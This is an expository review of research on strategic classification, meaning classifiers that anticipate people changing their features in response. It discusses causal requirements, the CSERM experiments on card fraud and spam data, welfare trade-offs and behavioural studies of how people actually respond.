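Miller and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that some causal knowledge is unavoidable. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a procedure that, for any data and costs, either finds a classifier that incentivises improvement or correctly reports that none exists. They show that such a procedure would also reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose we know that two variables are directly linked, but not which affects the other. We can treat the second as the outcome and set the costs so that people can change only the first. The procedure will then find a classifier that improves the outcome if the first variable affects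 the second, and report that none exists if the effect runs the other way. Running it once for each link is enough to find every direction.

The theorem assumes that wherever one variable affects another, some change to the first can raise the average of the second. Causal directions generally cannot be inferred from data collected without intervening, so no procedure could reliably incentivise improvement from clean data alone, though one could still succeed by luck in a single case. The theorem concerns improvement, whereas CSERM's objective is accuracy. But CSERM also needs causal information, to predict the effects of people's changes, and it gets this from the feature labels and the dirty data.

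The learner cannot infer from correct labels alone how people will respond. In the earlier example from Miller and colleagues, a score equal to the non-causal feature Z also leads people to raise the causal feature X. Suppose that raising X by a and Z by b costs ½(2a² − 2ab + b²). The best response is then to raise X by 1 and Z by 2, which raises the average outcome by 1. A learner that assumed people move at right angles to the boundary would miss the change in X and the resulting improvement.

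### Can a learner do without the labels?

Shavit and colleagues avoid needing labels by using published rules as experiments. To find the rule that raises outcomes most, the decision-maker first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. Then, for each visible feature, it publishes a rule that rewards only that feature and records how the average changes. With d visible features, d + 1 rounds are enough to estimate the best rule, and the decision-maker can run them at the same time on different groups. It does not need to know how many hidden features there are or what actions people can take.

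This works because the outcomes are linear and the decision is a continuous score, so everyone who responds to a given rule makes the same change. Under a yes-or-no classifier, only rejected people who are close enough to the boundary respond, and they change by different amounts. Even in the linear setting, the guarantee for predictive accuracy is weaker, because it requires that the rule fitted to people who have not responded overestimates the benefit of responding. Shavit and colleagues warn that accuracy falls substantially during the experiments, and they say the approach suits settings where outcomes arrive quickly.

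A more basic objection is that some features cannot be given a single label. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, point out that people often change visible features by acting on hidden ones. A student can raise an exam score by studying or by hiring someone to sit the exam, but only studying makes her better qualified, so the score is causal only when she studies. The test with wrong labels does not address this, because every feature in it had a correct label.

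Xie and colleagues model the actions instead. Unqualified people choose between manipulating, which the institution detects with some probability, and trying to improve, which succeeds with some probability. This fits the exam better, but the institution has to estimate those probabilities and how the costs of the two actions compare. Xie and colleagues propose doing so with controlled experiments, including one with audits strict enough to stop all manipulation. For CSERM, it might be more practical to split the feature where possible, for example by recording supervised and unsupervised exams separately.

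Shrivastava and colleagues don't use the labels because, they argue, institutions often lack the knowledge to assign them. They use clean data to estimate the chance of a good outcome given all the features, and apply the same estimate to people who change their features. They also assume that this chance depends on a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights, and never falls as the sum rises. A response can therefore never make someone's prospects worse. These assumptions exclude cases like the athlete who trains too hard, but they let the learner predict outcomes for combinations of features that nobody in the clean data had.

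Lemma 3 does not justify applying the clean-data estimate to people who have moved. The estimate would count the applicant who moves to (1.25, 0.75) as qualified, although her outcome is negative. In effect, Shrivastava and colleagues treat every feature as causal, which is reasonable if the features are skills or substantive qualifications, but risky if some are only signals.

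## What did the experiments find, and does accuracy lead people to improve?

Scoring a classifier in this setting requires knowing what each person's outcome would be after they respond to it. Ordinary datasets don't contain that information, so for their experiments Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated every response and built the outcome rule h* themselves. They compared CSERM with ordinary training (ERM) and with SERM, which anticipates changes in features but not in outcomes.

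### Three artificial problems

The first tests used linear classifiers on one causal and one correlative feature, with x_r equal to u before anyone responded. In one problem, three quarters of the people were in a region where positive and negative outcomes were mixed. ERM reached 54% accuracy because people with negative outcomes crossed its boundary. SERM raised the threshold to keep them out and reached 80%, the accuracy ERM would have had if nobody had responded. CSERM reached 89% by placing its boundary so that people with negative outcomes moved to a region where outcomes were positive.

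In the next problem, half of the people had positive outcomes and were clustered around the origin, and the other half had negative outcomes and were clustered around (−5.5, −5.5). Outcomes were positive only inside a circle around the origin, and people would move up to about 5.3 units to be accepted. ERM drew its boundary between the clusters, and the people with negative outcomes crossed it. SERM drew a stricter boundary that the people with positive outcomes had to move to reach. They moved, but this changed x_c and took them out of the circle, so SERM accepted people whose outcomes had become negative. Both methods were 50% accurate.

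The best classifier for this problem uses only x_r, the correlative feature. This is safe because people then change only x_r, which doesn't affect their outcomes. CSERM found this solution, though it took time. The example shows that relying on causal features is not always best. The zero-error theorem for causal features excludes such cases by assumption.

The last problem was XOR, a standard example of data that no straight line can separate. Two clusters with positive outcomes lay above and below the origin, and two with negative outcomes lay to its left and right. If nobody moved, the best line would separate one negative cluster from the rest and classify 75% of people correctly. When people moved in response to the classifier, ERM and SERM scored 50%. A perfect linear classifier exists because it can lead one of the negative clusters into a region where outcomes are positive. CSERM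 needed the exploration term to find this classifier and score 100%, because the data it collected without the term contained no useful information about that region.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld designed each problem to demonstrate one ability of their method. The results show that ignoring changes in outcomes can be disastrous, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Card fraud and spam

The larger tests started from two real datasets, one of card transactions made by European cardholders in September 2013 and one of social network users, some of them spammers. Horowitz and Rosenfeld chose some features to be causal, hid others to serve as u, and created the correlative features by multiplying part of u by a random matrix. They then trained a model on the original labels and used it, with some changes, as the true outcome rule.

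For card fraud, the rule was a small neural network with random outcomes near its boundary, so people could gain by moving away from the boundary. For spam, the rule was linear except for one causal feature, which helped up to a threshold and hurt beyond it.

Each method had 3,000 training examples. ERM and SERM received clean data only, while CSERM received 1,000 clean examples and then 200 dirty ones in each of ten rounds. The researchers set the costs so that about half of the people moved in the first round and averaged the results over 15 random splits of the data.

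| | Card fraud: accuracy | Net improvement | Welfare | Spam: accuracy | Net improvement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSERM with exploration | 87.8% | 12.2% | −0.65 | 92.7% | 3.1% | −0.23 |
| CSERM without exploration | 86.6% | 10.2% | −0.48 | 92.4% | 2.4% | −0.21 |
| SERM | 78.4% | 0.8% | −0.16 | 84.0% | −7.2% | −0.17 |
| Retraining on the latest data | 75.8% | 0.5% | −0.06 | 77.2% | −2.1% | 0.07 |
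| ERM | 66.7% | 0.3% | 0.25 | 75.4% | 0.4% | 0.23 |
| Retraining on causal features only | 63.6% | 0.3% | 0.4 | 79.1% | −0.8% | 0.2 |
| ERM if nobody responds | 77.5% | – | – | 91.2% | – | – |

Welfare here is the average prediction (+1 or −1) minus the average cost of moving. It is 1 if the classifier accepts everyone at no cost and −1 if it rejects everyone.

On card fraud, CSERM with exploration was about ten percentage points more accurate than ERM would have been if nobody had responded. Responses helped because 13.8% of people changed from a negative outcome to a positive one, and only 1.7% changed from positive to negative. CSERM without exploration gained about three points between the first round and the last, so more than half of its lead over SERM came before the learner had any dirty data.

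On spam, the gain came mainly from avoiding harm. SERM relied on the feature that becomes harmful, and 7.2% of people went from a positive outcome to a negative one. SERM treats outcomes as fixed, so its estimated accuracy was 91.2% when its true accuracy was 84.0%. CSERM's estimate was also too high, at 97.0% against a true 92.7%. A version of CSERM with access to the true h* and u had no such gap on spam, which suggests that the gap came from errors in the learned outcome model h. A learner that uses h to choose f will tend to pick classifiers whose accuracy h overestimates.

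The simulated people make exactly the best responses that CSERM predicts, so these tests measure its gains when people behave as it assumes. They can't show how much a bank would gain. In the card-fraud data, for example, every feature except the transaction amount is a principal component, a statistical mixture of the original variables that nobody can adjust directly. It is also hard to see how changing these features could turn a fraudulent transaction into an honest one. The 12.2% net improvement reflects the outcome rule that the researchers built and is not evidence about fraud.

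Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) acknowledge in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that most work in this area combines real data with simulated behaviour. Better data collection would not fully solve this problem because, as Góis and colleagues point out, no real dataset contains the counterfactual outcomes.

### Why did causal features alone do so badly?

The lowest accuracy on card fraud, 63.6%, came from a learner that used only causal features and retrained on all the data collected so far. It never anticipated people's responses, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 2026 theorems in favour of causal features. Such a learner puts its boundary where positive and negative outcomes look equally likely. Everyone who moves stops at that boundary, so about half of them will have negative outcomes.

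Retraining does not fix this. If x_c and u are independent, people's responses cause only covariate shift, which does not require a different boundary. The classifier in the zero-error theorem has a stricter boundary because it accounts for people's responses in advance.

The second theorem does cover learners that ignore responses, but it limits cross-entropy, not the error rate. Suppose half of a group have positive outcomes and the model gives everyone in the group a 50% chance of one. The cross-entropy is one bit per person, which can be within the theorem's limit, but predicting the same outcome for the whole group will be wrong for half of them. The theorem also assumes that x_c and u are independent, which the construction of these tests doesn't ensure.

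### What happens when moving costs more?

Horowitz and Rosenfeld repeated the tests with costs from half to four times the standard level. The table gives the results for CSERM with exploration.

| Cost of moving | Card fraud: CSERM | SERM | CSERM's net improvement | Spam: CSERM | SERM | CSERM's net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 91.5% | 79.7% | 15.3% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 6.4% |
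| Standard | 87.8% | 78.4% | 12.2% | 92.7% | 84.0% | 3.1% |
| Double | 82.8% | 77.8% | 6.3% | 89.3% | 87.1% | −1.3% |
| Four times | 79.1% | 77.5% | 2.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% | −1.6% |

CSERM's advantage over SERM nearly disappears at the highest cost of changing features. Fewer people then do so, so fewer outcomes change, and SERM loses less accuracy by assuming that outcomes are fixed. CSERM therefore offers little benefit to an institution whose subjects find it hard to change their features. The appendix text mistakenly states that the gap shrinks as costs fall, but its tables show the opposite.

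On spam, CSERM left people with worse outcomes overall once the cost had doubled, even though it was still the more accurate method. Errors in h do not explain this, because the version with access to the true h* and u also had a net improvement of −1.9% at that cost, and none of its subjects went from a negative outcome to a positive one.

### Why can the most accurate classifier fail to improve outcomes?

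Everyone who moves gets accepted, so the classifier is right about a person who moves only if her outcome is positive afterwards. Maximizing accuracy therefore favors classifiers that lead people towards positive outcomes. But a classifier can be equally right about someone with a negative outcome if it makes acceptance too hard to be worth pursuing and rejects her.

An example in the appendix of *Causal Strategic Classification* shows how much the goals of accuracy and improvement can differ. One cluster of people starts with positive outcomes and another with negative ones. Half of the negative cluster could reach a positive outcome by changing their causal feature, but the other half never could because their u is too low.

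The best classifier for improvement gets everyone in the negative cluster to move to its boundary. Half of them improve, but the classifier also accepts the other half, who can't. If the clusters are the same size, a quarter of the population improves and the classifier is 75% accurate, because it is right about all of the positive cluster and half of the negative one. A stricter classifier reaches 100% accuracy, but nobody improves, because only people who already have positive outcomes can reach its boundary, and they keep those outcomes when they move.

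In the card-fraud test, accuracy and improvement rose together because the outcome rule put many people in a noisy region from which they could reach a better one. Accuracy may not bring improvement under other outcome rules, so an institution that values improvement has to include it in the objective.

### Do people benefit when the institution anticipates them?

Even when outcomes improve, people may be worse off. Among the methods in the first table, the more accurate the method was on card fraud, the lower the welfare. Under CSERM with exploration, 60.1% of people moved, and fewer than a quarter of them went from a negative outcome to a positive one. Welfare was −0.65, which implies that the people who moved spent at least 1.4 on average, when acceptance was worth 2 to them. Much of that effort probably came from people who already had positive outcomes and had to meet a stricter standard.

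Góis and colleagues study this conflict in general. They compare the most accurate rule for people who never respond with the most accurate rule for people who do. They call incentives aligned if switching from the first rule to the second leaves people at least as well off on average.

In the short term, the rule that anticipates people's responses leaves them worse off. Under the assumptions of Proposition 6.7, which include a flexible set of possible rules and a favourable direction for each causal feature, this rule is more demanding than one that ignores those responses. It accepts fewer people, and some of those it still accepts must make more effort to be accepted.

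The answer can change if a wrong acceptance hurts the person later, as when a borrower defaults and loses her home. Let δ be the value of acceptance and δ₂ the later loss from a wrong one. Proposition 6.8 states that alignment requires

δ₂ > (C + δR) / G.

Here C is the average increase in the cost of moving, and R is the share of people who lose their acceptance. G is the share who stop being wrongly accepted, either because their outcomes become positive or because the new rule rejects them.

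In their worked example, acceptance is worth 0.5. The rule that ignores people's responses accepts 87.25% of people, including 16.16% wrongly. The rule that accounts for those responses accepts 75%, all correctly, and the average cost rises only slightly, from about 0.055 to 0.0625. People are better off on average under the second rule if the later loss from wrong acceptance is more than about 0.43. Since this is less than the value of acceptance, the second rule can be better for people on average even when being wrongly accepted is better than being rejected. Some people who would have gamed the first rule improve under the second, so they are still accepted and avoid the later loss.

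That average includes people who lose out, since the share of people accepted falls by 12 percentage points. The people in the model also ignore the later loss when they choose how to respond.

The same reasoning gives a rough lower bound for the 2023 experiments. On card fraud, switching from ERM to CSERM with exploration reduced welfare by 0.90. ERM was wrong about 33.3% of people, so the switch can't have removed wrong acceptances for more than that share of people. People would prefer CSERM on average only if each wrong acceptance later harmed them by at least 0.90 / 0.333, or 2.7, which is more than the 2 they gain from being accepted. On spam, the harm would have to be at least 1.9. These figures leave out any value people place on a better outcome for its own sake, such as greater skill.

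### Should welfare be the goal?

Rosenfeld has since argued for going beyond the focus on accuracy that he and Horowitz adopted as a first step. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that maximising accuracy is already a welfare objective of an odd kind, in which everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction, whatever it is. This suits a patient who wants a correct diagnosis better than an applicant who wants a loan. They propose maximising the average of

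w(x) · u(x, y; π),

where u is what a person gains under the policy π, and w is a weight that a policymaker chooses, for example to favour people on low incomes.

They also criticise strategic classification for ignoring scarcity. CSERM can accept any number of people, but a university has a fixed number of places. When one applicant raises her score, the others need higher scores to get in, so each person's best response depends on what everyone else does.

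Rosenfeld and Xu consider several opposing views. One is that better data and methods will eventually solve these problems, much as training language models to predict the next word gave them abilities far beyond that task. They reply that resources will still be scarce, but concede that they may be wrong. Another is that researchers could develop learning and economic policy separately and combine them later. They respond by citing research on fairness, which arose as a field because social aims needed to be part of the learning objective.

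Other critics object to welfare economics itself, because it compares benefits between people, often assumes rational behaviour and relies on a central planner. The economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach focuses on whether people can achieve what they seek. Some machine-learning researchers want to use methods of collective choice to decide what systems should aim for. Rosenfeld and Xu see these approaches as complementary to their own.

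The card-fraud results support Horowitz and Rosenfeld's criticism of accuracy, but they also show why the choice of welfare measure matters. A rule that accepted everyone would score a perfect 1 on the measure in the table, no matter how many people later defaulted. A usable objective has to count the later harm to people who default, the institution's losses or the limited supply of loans.

### Do real people make best responses?

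All of these accuracy and welfare figures assume that people respond optimally. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated people with biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh losses and misjudge probabilities. Across six datasets, classifiers trained for optimal responses were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate on the biased responses. In these tests, responding did not change people's outcomes. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) used language models to generate the responses, because people may ask chatbots where to direct their effort.

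In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. Participants saw a bar chart of the weights an algorithm gave to features such as a résumé and an interview, and divided ten hours of preparation among the features. Each feature's score rose by 5 points an hour for the first four hours spent on it, 2.5 for the next four and 1 after that.

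| Features and weights | Participants | Optimal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the features had unequal weights, participants spent too little time on the most important one, by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-feature case, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important feature, although the best choice was to spend none. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such mistakes can help or hurt the institution, depending on whether the people they keep below the threshold are mostly unqualified or mostly qualified.

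The task was hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether anyone's true outcome changed. Its results still count against the assumption that people best-respond exactly, even when the costs are simple and people can see the weights. The consequences for CSERM would depend on which features people neglect. If a classifier gives most weight to a causal feature and people spread their effort too widely, fewer of them will improve than the simulations predict.
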